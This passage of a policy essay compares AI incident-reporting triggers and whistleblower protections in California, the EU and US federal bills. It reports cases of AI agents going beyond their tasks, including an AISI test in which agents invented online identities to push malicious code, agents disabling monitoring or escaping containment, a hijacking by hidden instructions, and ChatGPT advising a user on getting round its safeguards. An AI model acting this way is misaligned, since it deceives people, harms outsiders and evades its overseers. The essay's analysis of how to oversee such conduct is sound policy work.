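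Focusing reports on surprising events can also make recurring problems harder to notice. Arnold and Llerena expect some events to become less important to report once people understand them. Hoefer values near misses partly because they can show what "nearly fails repeatedly". Twenty escapes by the same route show that the developer has not closed it, even if the twentieth surprises nobody. A law could require individual reports of new kinds of event and regular totals for familiar ones. The American medical device regulator accepted such summaries for years, but wrongly kept the totals from the public.

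Authorities also can't use light reports to answer Arnold and Llerena's questions about Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena would therefore give authorities the power to investigate after a serious event. Without that power, a state would learn of many incidents but get few explanations.

### Proposals in California

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen Senate Bill 53, which it had not supported until after the Governor signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these narrowly, as behaviour that "could bypass" an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential data. The law's reporting duty already covers unreleased models, so the proposal would add the monitoring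 and the new kind of incident.

If California used this wording as a reporting trigger, the trigger would be danger-based because the wording includes "could". But it would cover little apart from attacks like the one on Hugging Face. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that shut down a hospital's booking server without exposing data, an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring, or the model that sent visa applications to the State Department.

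Some objections to OpenAI's request concern competition. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, told Fortune that wider duties would force smaller developers to spend more on staff and technology, and could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that OpenAI made a similar argument a year earlier, when it wrote to the Governor that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs.

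This objection is stronger against monitoring than against reporting. OpenAI says improving the security of its own training and evaluation took "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. Writing a short notice about an incident a company has already found takes very little work, and a company that can afford to train a model above California's computing threshold can presumably manage that. Kimura himself accepts that the industry may need such protections anyway.

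Governor Gavin Newsom went further in September, ordering state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to expand mandatory reporting to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The phrase implies that no injury is required, but it doesn't specify which losses of control should be reported. Some of the 80 or more that OpenAI has acknowledged to the state may have been trivial.

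The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office. The Governor's announcement, which Random Lengths News published, lists expanded incident reporting among the report's proposals. It also proposes shortening the time limit for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

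A shorter limit would achieve little without a wider definition. As the state reads the present definition, OpenAI would not have had to report the Hugging Face attack even under a 48-hour limit. The state would mainly hear sooner about deaths and injuries, which it is likely to hear about anyway. With a wider definition, 48 hours could be useful for a bare notice but too short for a proper analysis. Arnold and Llerena think only a small subset of the most severe incidents needs a rapid response and that many others, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, could wait longer.

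Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December.

### Proposals in Washington

The federal government already has a danger-based definition, but companies don't have to follow it. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the two terms that matter here:

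- A control incident is an event in which an agent's significant "uninstructed" actions undermine the rules or safeguards by which its operator limits the task or keeps the agent under human oversight. The rules can be implicit.
- A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

Hoefer notes that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The visa applications would probably qualify. The near-miss category is much broader, because it covers the risk of an incident that may itself do no harm. A badly configured test environment might qualify even if no agent has left it yet. A category this broad seems fine in a voluntary scheme, but it would be too loose for a law with penalties.

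A TechRadar article argues that the definition is too narrow in another way. If an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, so they fall outside the definition. A mandatory rule should probably cover both hijacked agents and agents that break out unprompted, because the victim suffers the same damage. The distinction does have some logic, since a hijacked agent mostly reveals a weakness against attackers, while an unprompted breakout reveals something about the model.

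The White House has said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it has put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer. Several bills are before Congress, but only one of those in the table is mainly about reporting incidents.

| Bill | What it would do | Reporting trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Require developers of designated models to report to the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovery | A list of dangerous events and capabilities |
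| AI Agent Accountability Act | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents | None described |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Direct NIST to write standards for using agents securely, including tamper-proof logs | None described |

Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists what developers would have to report under the first bill. The list includes models that attempt to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. None of these requires harm, and the last doesn't require an event, since a company would have to report what its model can do even if the model has never done it. OpenAI warned in August that its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and under this bill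 the company might have had to tell the Department of Commerce as well. Developers could send an initial report and add to it later. To address the worry about unnecessary reports, the bill would have Commerce set the thresholds after consulting developers and researchers.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a liability bill, on 1 October 2026, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The bill would extend the main federal computer-crime law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. It would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

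This bill could make companies less willing to report near misses. Hoefer warns that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Under a test of what the developer "had reason to know", a report of a harmless escape in March would help prove liability for a harmful one in June. Legislators could reduce the problem by barring the use of the report itself in court while letting prosecutors prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. They would be unwise to excuse the conduct altogether, because a company could then avoid liability by reporting a danger and doing nothing about it.

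None of these bills looks likely to pass soon. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress and that President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation. But there is some support in both parties. Ten House members wrote to House leaders that voluntary self-reporting was not enough, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*.

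### What each trigger would catch: 122 test runs

On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems and contained the problem within roughly an hour. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times on several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

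Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Shivam, in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several online identities to win over its maintainer, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm.

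The test was unusual in that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against hacking. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* adds that neither model is commercially available in the form AISI tested, and that the institute wants readers to interpret the incident with caution.

Suppose a developer had found the same 19 actions in its own tests. The counts below are estimates because some of the definitions are debatable.

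| Trigger | How much would be reportable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's three harm categories | Nothing | No death, injury or other known harm |
| California's deception category | Probably nothing | The known deception was aimed at outsiders |
| EU AI Act's serious incident | Probably nothing | No known harm of a listed kind |
| OpenAI's August wording | Some of the 19 actions, including the malicious code | It covers only conduct that could expose a third party's confidential information |
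| AI Incident Reporting Act | Possibly some | An agent may have tried to evade oversight |
| Federal control incident (voluntary) | Up to 19 actions, in 10 runs | Agents went beyond the task without instruction |
| Arnold and Llerena's test | The whole episode, probably in one report | Unexpected behaviour and a failure of containment |

According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", and the incident was more severe than the institute had anticipated. But California's deception category covers only deception of the developer, so it excludes an agent that invents people to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code, however dangerous the trick is. A harm-based trigger would also make reporting depend on chance, because the same conduct might have harmed everyone who installed the software if the reviewer had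 been less careful.

The number of reports depends on how incidents are counted as well as on the trigger. The federal definition covers an occurrence involving "one or more" agents, so a company could count this as 19 incidents, 10 or one. A single report with 19 short entries would contain the same information as 19 reports and take much less time to read. A legislature worried about over-reporting could keep the wide trigger and require one report for each evaluation.

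Reports should also include the number of runs in which nothing happened. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. All the other models together did so in one of 79 runs. This difference matters more for judging the models than the total of 19 does, but a company could satisfy most of these proposals without mentioning it.

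California's law didn't apply to AISI, because it tests models and doesn't develop them. But the act covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's models, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces, so with a wider trigger Anthropic and OpenAI might have had to report once they learned what had happened. AISI published its findings on 4 August, a week after it discovered the problem. A company that discovered the same problem in its own product would have more to lose by publishing it, and under the harm-based rules it wouldn't have to report it.

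## Which kinds of harm should count?

A law that covers near misses still has to specify which harms count. The laws in force all cover death and physical injury, but the EU's list is much longer than California's. Neither list names psychological harm, although it is central to many of the lawsuits against chatbot companies.

### The case for a short list

The shortest list anyone is likely to defend contains death, serious injury and disruption to critical infrastructure. All three usually leave evidence outside the company. Officials can also compare them across borders, because a death is the same kind of event in Texas as in France.

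A short list is also more likely to survive a change of government. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give less priority to enforcing rules against practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. EU law generally forbids such practices unless they have a good justification. If an American reporting law covered discrimination, companies might have to report a biased hiring tool under one president but not the next, while a death would count under both.

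Critical infrastructure is the least settled of the three. The AI Act takes its definition from an EU directive, which covers any asset, network or system necessary for a service crucial to society, the economy, public health or the environment. A water company's control room clearly qualifies. Hugging Face might, if enough essential services relied on the software it hosts. The US government's list of 16 critical sectors has long included shopping centres and casinos, so a legislature that used that list could cover far more than it intended.

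*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a more general distinction between tangible and intangible harm. A harm is tangible if it is observable, verifiable and definitive, and intangible if nobody can directly observe it or it has no material or physical effect. CSET applied its categories to nearly 300 entries in the AI Incident Database between 2022 and 2024. The database's instructions required annotators to ignore whether an AI was involved when deciding whether any loss, damage or injury had occurred. This is useful because people often agree that someone was hurt and disagree only about the cause.

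The distinction between tangible and intangible harm concerns evidence and has little to do with importance, since a false accusation can ruin someone's life without causing any physical damage. The distinction is also harder to apply than it looks, as *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) points out. If a fake sexual image of a woman makes her so anxious that she loses her job, an intangible harm has had a tangible result. A reporting law could therefore cover intangible harms that leave evidence a company can recognise.

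### How the European Commission reads its own list

The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems has to interpret even core terms such as "serious harm" to health. Its reading resembles the test in EU medical device law, which includes life-threatening illness, bodily impairment and conditions that require a hospital stay. Someone admitted to hospital with delusions would seem to meet that test, but someone who becomes severely depressed at home might not. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models is clearer because it expressly covers mental health.

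Because the definition includes indirect harm, a provider can't avoid the duty to report just because a human made the final decision, for example when a bank refuses a loan because an AI system misjudged the applicant. But the word "indirectly" sets no clear limit. If the applicant then loses her business and becomes ill, the system may have contributed to her illness too. The provider has to report only if a causal link is at least reasonably likely, and such a link is harder to establish with each further step.

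The Act's requirement that a disruption to critical infrastructure be irreversible probably excludes most outages, such as a day-long power cut. If an AI system shuts down part of a grid and destroys transformers that take a year to replace, the provider will find it much harder to call the disruption reversible. The requirement makes little sense for hospitals or emergency call centres, where an hour's outage could kill people. The provider would have to report those deaths anyway, but not an outage that happened to kill nobody.

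### Money, discrimination and the environment

Financial loss is the easiest harm to add because it is tangible and can be measured in dollars, but the threshold is hard to set. California's $1 billion threshold is so high that few events will reach it. A much lower one would still treat victims unequally, since a family can lose its home over a $5,000 loss, while a $500,000 loss may have little effect on a large company. Lawmakers could address this by also counting how many people lost money.

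Discrimination is harder because it is often visible only in statistics. A rejected job applicant doesn't know how the hiring tool treated everyone else. The AI Act also requires a report of discrimination only if it infringed obligations under EU law, so a company that files one comes close to admitting that it broke the law. Companies will be reluctant to do that, and their lawyers will often have a credible argument that the practice was justified.

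A measured difference between groups would make a better trigger for reporting. In 1978, American employment regulators adopted a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as evidence of an adverse effect if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 70%, and the company could report this without conceding that it did anything unlawful. The rule would produce false alarms when few people apply and would miss discrimination that doesn't show up in selection rates, but it would be much easier to apply than the present test. Other breaches of rights, such as a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition system picks out the wrong person, can be identified without statistics.

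Environmental harm should count when an AI system causes it in a specific incident, such as opening the wrong valve at a chemical plant and poisoning a river. The electricity and water that data centres use may do more damage in total, but that damage comes from normal, continuous operation, so regular disclosure suits it better than incident reporting. The AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption, under rules separate from those on incidents.

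### How the count changes with the definition

The public databases give very different totals. The OECD's monitor collected 435 cases in one month in early 2026. At that pace, it would collect more than 14 times as many in a year as the AI Incident Database recorded in 2025. Part of the gap comes from the definition, since the monitor includes hazards as well as incidents. The rest probably comes from how each database finds and groups its cases. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission wants its reporting rules to align with the OECD's monitor, but the totals will not be comparable while the Commission's rules cover only serious harm.

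MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the choice of categories matters even when the cases stay the same. It uses a language model to rate each entry in the AI Incident Database on 13 kinds of harm. Ten come from CSET, and MIT adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation. One incident can fall into several categories, so adding up the category totals would count some incidents more than once. The lowest rating, "negligible", also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

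Figures from a single company vary even more. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of child-safety reports it sends to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's referrals to police. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

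| What OpenAI counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | A typical week in 2025 | About 1.2 million |
| Child-safety reports to the clearing house | January to June 2026 | 126,597 |
| Referrals to law enforcement | July to September 2026 | Over 200 |
| Losses of control of agents during testing | Disclosed by November 2026 | More than 80 |

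OpenAI sent roughly 300 times as many child-safety reports per month as police referrals. The two have different reporting thresholds, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more common child exploitation is on ChatGPT than planned violence. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, and the company can examine the material itself. A police referral requires a prediction about what a person will do, and OpenAI decides for itself how likely the violence must be. Few if any of the events in the table would count as critical safety incidents under California law.

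### Suicide and delusions

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm. In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI over alleged harm to users, particularly teenagers, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

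It is hard to establish what part a chatbot played in any one of these cases. Someone who talks about suicide with ChatGPT might have been just as ill without it, and some users may be alive because it directed them to help. In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company didn't compare the vulnerable users in its October figures with similar people who don't use chatbots, so the figures don't measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed.

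This uncertainty is a better reason to be careful about blame than to leave such cases out of a reporting rule. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory must report a death once it reasonably suspects that its model was involved. A company that receives a detailed complaint from a dead user's family, with the chat logs attached, would often have that suspicion. California's Senate Bill 53 would probably not require a report, because a chatbot that encourages a user to harm himself has not obviously escaped anyone's control, and a single death is far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

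A regulator could also ask about safeguard failures, which are easier to verify than changes in someone's mind. OpenAI has acknowledged that its model's safety performance can degrade during long conversations, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT* reports that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that ChatGPT's alerts to parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. A company can measure both problems without diagnosing anyone or proving that a conversation caused a death.

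California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, applies to "companion chatbots". Whether a system counts as one depends partly on whether it can sustain a relationship over many interactions, as Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* explains. As enacted, the law requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

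This avoids the problem of causation, but the number will be hard to interpret. A chatbot that recognised no crises would produce a total of zero. Better detection would raise the total, and so would more users. The law doesn't require companies to report how many crises the system missed or how many users died. A regulator could learn more from the share of realistic test conversations in which the chatbot failed to respond properly, provided someone other than the company chose the conversations.

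### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected conversations about gun violence by the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that the plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim two employees who reviewed the account considered the user a credible threat and recommended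 contacting Canadian authorities. OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company.

OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). In a letter to Canadian ministers, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Evidence of planning is a narrower test than evidence of risk, because a user who repeatedly says she wants to kill people, but never says whom or when, might pose a risk without revealing a plan.

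OpenAI had already loosened its criteria when O'Leary wrote. Reviewers no longer had to identify a target, means and timing to conclude that violence might be imminent, and mental health experts helped with difficult cases. She said the company would refer the same account to the police under the new rules. She said only that the change had happened "several months" earlier, and OpenAI didn't give Global News an exact date when asked (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, the company evidently hadn't applied them to this old case. In March, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

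Referrals seem to have risen enormously. Before the change, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, it would refer more than 800 a year. Some of the increase could come from more users or better detection, and Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no baseline. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The report would be much more informative if it gave the number of accounts reviewers considered as well as the number they referred.

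A referral might not have prevented the attack. The police already knew about the shooter's mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home and later returned them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. Lower reporting thresholds also send police to the homes of people who would never have hurt anyone. Mint describes a teenager in Texas who role-played a school shooting with ChatGPT at length. OpenAI didn't report him, and employees know of no violence he has committed since. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues for more openness about how companies make these decisions instead of wider police reporting.

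The duty to warn the police about a dangerous person is separate from the duty to tell a safety regulator that a model behaved dangerously. The first could apply even if the chatbot had behaved perfectly. In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had discussed violent scenarios with the shooter and advised her on getting round its safeguards, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*. If that is accurate, the model failed, and a regulator should hear about it whether or not the user is a threat. Police can do very little with a report about faulty safeguards, and an AI regulator shouldn't collect files on individual users.

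Neither duty clearly existed. Global News reports that Canada's privacy law doesn't require companies to take such cases to the police, and British Columbia's Premier, David Eby, has called for a national minimum threshold. OpenAI argues in court that it had no duty to warn. One plaintiff cites a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Bill C-34, which was still before Parliament in September, would require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

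The shooting also shows how much Senate Bill 53's definition leaves out. Even if ChatGPT had contributed materially to all 35 deaths and injuries, that would be too few, because the definition requires more than 50. A shooting with a higher total probably wouldn't have qualified either, since a shooting carried out by a human doesn't seem to fit any of the act's three pathways. The European definition might cover the shooting, because one death is enough and the model's contribution can be indirect.

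A duty to warn could discourage companies from looking for danger. A Korean lawyer's column, 정 (2026), *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, points out that a company that screens conversations may face more liability than one that doesn't. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum level of monitoring, but that would increase surveillance of everyone else's conversations.

### Many small harms

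A model can do great harm without causing any single event that meets a definition of an incident. Suppose a company's hiring tool screens two million applications from women in a year, and a flaw lowers their chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. About 20,000 women lose an interview over the year, not on any one day, and none of them could file a complaint because none can tell that she was affected.

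California's definition of catastrophic risk misses this kind of harm because of its "single incident" rule, and changing the numerical thresholds wouldn't help. If an AI agent defrauded a million people of $2,000 each in separate conversations, the losses would total $2 billion, but the company could argue that these were a million small incidents. The state could reply that one flaw caused them all, but the act doesn't specify whether a shared cause makes them one incident.

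The EU's rules cover repeated harm better, but not completely. Each death is reportable by itself, so 60 deaths linked to a chatbot could lead to 60 reports, and an authority could notice the pattern. The AI Act also has a category for "widespread infringement", which covers breaches of EU law that harm the collective interests of people in several member states. This category could apply to the hiring tool if employers across Europe used it. But it requires a breach of the law, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that makes many users slightly lonelier.

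Incident databases have the same weakness. MIT cautions that its tracker misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses, because it rates incidents one at a time. A similar problem can occur within one user's history. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that some risks become clear only from a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations, even if each message looks harmless.

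A legislature could require events to be counted together if they share a cause, such as the same flaw in the same model, and set the threshold on their total over a year. The company would usually have to find the connection itself, because only it can see all the cases, and it might prefer not to look. Regular totals would make a pattern harder to ignore, since a regulator that receives the number of complaints, crisis referrals and failed safeguard tests every quarter can see a rise before anyone has explained it. The totals would have to come with the number of users, or a product could look dangerous only because many people use it. This method doesn't suit some diffuse harms. If thousands of firms each employ a few fewer people because of AI, no developer can count the lost jobs from its own records, so labour statistics are a better place to look for them.

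## Which warnings can an employee give and keep legal protection?

Most American laws that protect private employees who report their employers cover only illegal conduct. Many AI dangers break no law, including most of the near misses and slow harms that companies don't have to report. California now protects some employees who warn of a lawful danger, but only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. New York and the UK set no such minimum, and neither would a bill in Congress that the Senate has not yet passed.

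### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In 2024, OpenAI asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company, to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or give up nearly $2 million in vested equity. He refused to sign. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law offered him little protection.

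In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A law cancelling the agreements would solve only the first problem.

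The letter asked companies to drop agreements that bar criticism about risks and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked them not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets. The risks they had in mind ranged from inequality and misinformation to human extinction, and no American law or bill since has protected warnings about all of them.

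An advantage of tying protection to illegality is that a court can check whether the reported conduct breaks a law. This works well in banking or aviation, where detailed rules forbid most of what an employee might find alarming. Far fewer rules apply to AI developers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects warnings of danger, but it covers only government employees.

### California's two tiers

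California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law. Senate Bill 53 gave AI employees more to report under this rule, because it created new duties that a developer can breach. According to the Institute for Law & AI, any employee may now report that:

- a large developer has made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them;
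- a developer has not reported a critical safety incident on time;
- a large developer is not following its published safety framework, or has changed it materially without publishing a justification;
- a developer has not published the transparency report required for a new model, or has left out required information.

The safety frameworks may be the most useful of these, because they contain specific promises. Suppose a company has promised to test every new model's ability to help make a biological weapon, and skips the test. Any employee could report this without having to estimate how many people the model might kill.

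The reasonable-belief standard also helps employees where the law is unclear. Lawyers can disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Once METR had published its findings about faked activity logs, an OpenAI employee could reasonably have believed that the company had missed its reporting deadline. If she had told the state so, she would probably have been protected, even if a court later decided that no report was due.

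The second tier covers dangers that involve no violation of law. It protects only "covered employees", whom the act defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety if it results from a catastrophic risk.

It is unclear which employees California's AI law protects. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, since that work helps prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading would include only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may eventually decide, but an employee has to choose whether to speak before she knows whether she is protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow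 eligibility to late amendments.

A reasonable argument for the restriction is that the people who manage these risks can judge them best, so their reports will be better informed. The restriction also excludes employees who may notice a danger first. An engineer who maintains a company's servers might find that an agent has been running programs nobody told it to run. If her job doesn't include managing the risk of critical safety incidents, the second tier doesn't protect her, and she would have to find a breach of the law or persuade a covered colleague to make the report.

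### The 49-death example

Under Senate Bill 53, a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 people. The Institute for Law & AI gives an example of a warning that the law does not protect because the risk is too small. Suppose a covered employee believes that a new model could help someone release a toxin in a railway station and kill 49 people. The company plans to release the model anyway and has broken none of its commitments. The employee would not be protected if she warned the Attorney General.

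This exact case would be rare. The act counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 49 deaths and two serious injuries would be enough. The threshold is also a material risk of exceeding 50, which can exist even when the most likely number of victims is lower. Someone who expects about 49 deaths will usually think that 60 or 80 are possible too, and could report that possibility.

The bigger problem with the threshold is that it requires an employee to estimate the casualties of an event that has never happened, knowing that her job may depend on whether a court finds her estimate reasonable.

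The definition's other limits can exclude much bigger dangers, such as a cyberattack that a human directs. They can also exclude deaths that occur in separate incidents, so an employee who foresees 500 such deaths may have less protection than one who foresees 51 in a single incident.

In practice, employees have worried about smaller dangers. According to the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, two OpenAI employees recommended contacting the Canadian authorities about the future shooter. If the employees had called the police themselves, neither tier would clearly have protected them, because the danger was not a catastrophic risk and OpenAI had no obvious legal duty to warn anyone.

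### Contractors, channels and penalties in California

Neither tier covers contractors, although AI companies often hire them to look for weaknesses in models and evaluate safety. A contractor who works full-time for one company for a long time could argue in court that she is really an employee. Outside organisations that evaluate models have no protection under the act either. The state's labour law also applies only to employees whose contracts come under Californian law, so it may not help a Californian company's staff in Texas or London.

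If a danger breaks no law, the act protects a covered employee only when she reports it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The act protects a warning to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, only if the warning involves a breach of the law. The act does not define "federal authority", and the term might not include members of Congress.

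The act doesn't expressly protect anyone who goes to the press or the public, even if the danger is imminent. It therefore wouldn't have given Kokotajlo the freedom to criticise OpenAI in public.

Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its response and tell its board about the reports every quarter. These requirements make it harder for a manager to suppress a warning.

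An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. If she honestly believes a model is dangerous, but for poor reasons, she can report it, yet she may have no claim under the act if the company identifies and fires her. The act doesn't explicitly forbid the company to try to identify her, which may be easy if only a few people can use the channel.

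The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of these protections, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the act. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $10,000 in about ten minutes. The employee's right to sue is a stronger deterrent, because she can win damages and a court order. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed her anyway.

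That rule only helps if the law protected the original warning. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if the launch she opposed was lawful and not catastrophic, California's whistleblower rules may not have protected her objection, whatever the company's motive was.

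### What the federal bill would protect

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill that Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would protect two kinds of report.

The first concerns an "AI security vulnerability", which the bill defines as "any failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow" someone, such as a foreign government, to steal or otherwise acquire emerging AI technology. No theft has to occur first, so an employee could report that too many colleagues can copy a model's weights. Under Senate Bill 53, by contrast, her company would have to report even an actual theft only if it led to an injury. The technology has to be at or near the state of the art, so weak protection of an old model would not count.

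The second concerns an "AI violation", which can be either of these:

- "any violation of Federal law" related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI;
- "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that these activities may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so it would not exclude the employee who foresees 49. It also applies to any employer in commerce, not only AI developers, so a nurse could use it to report that her hospital was ignoring the dangers of a diagnostic tool.

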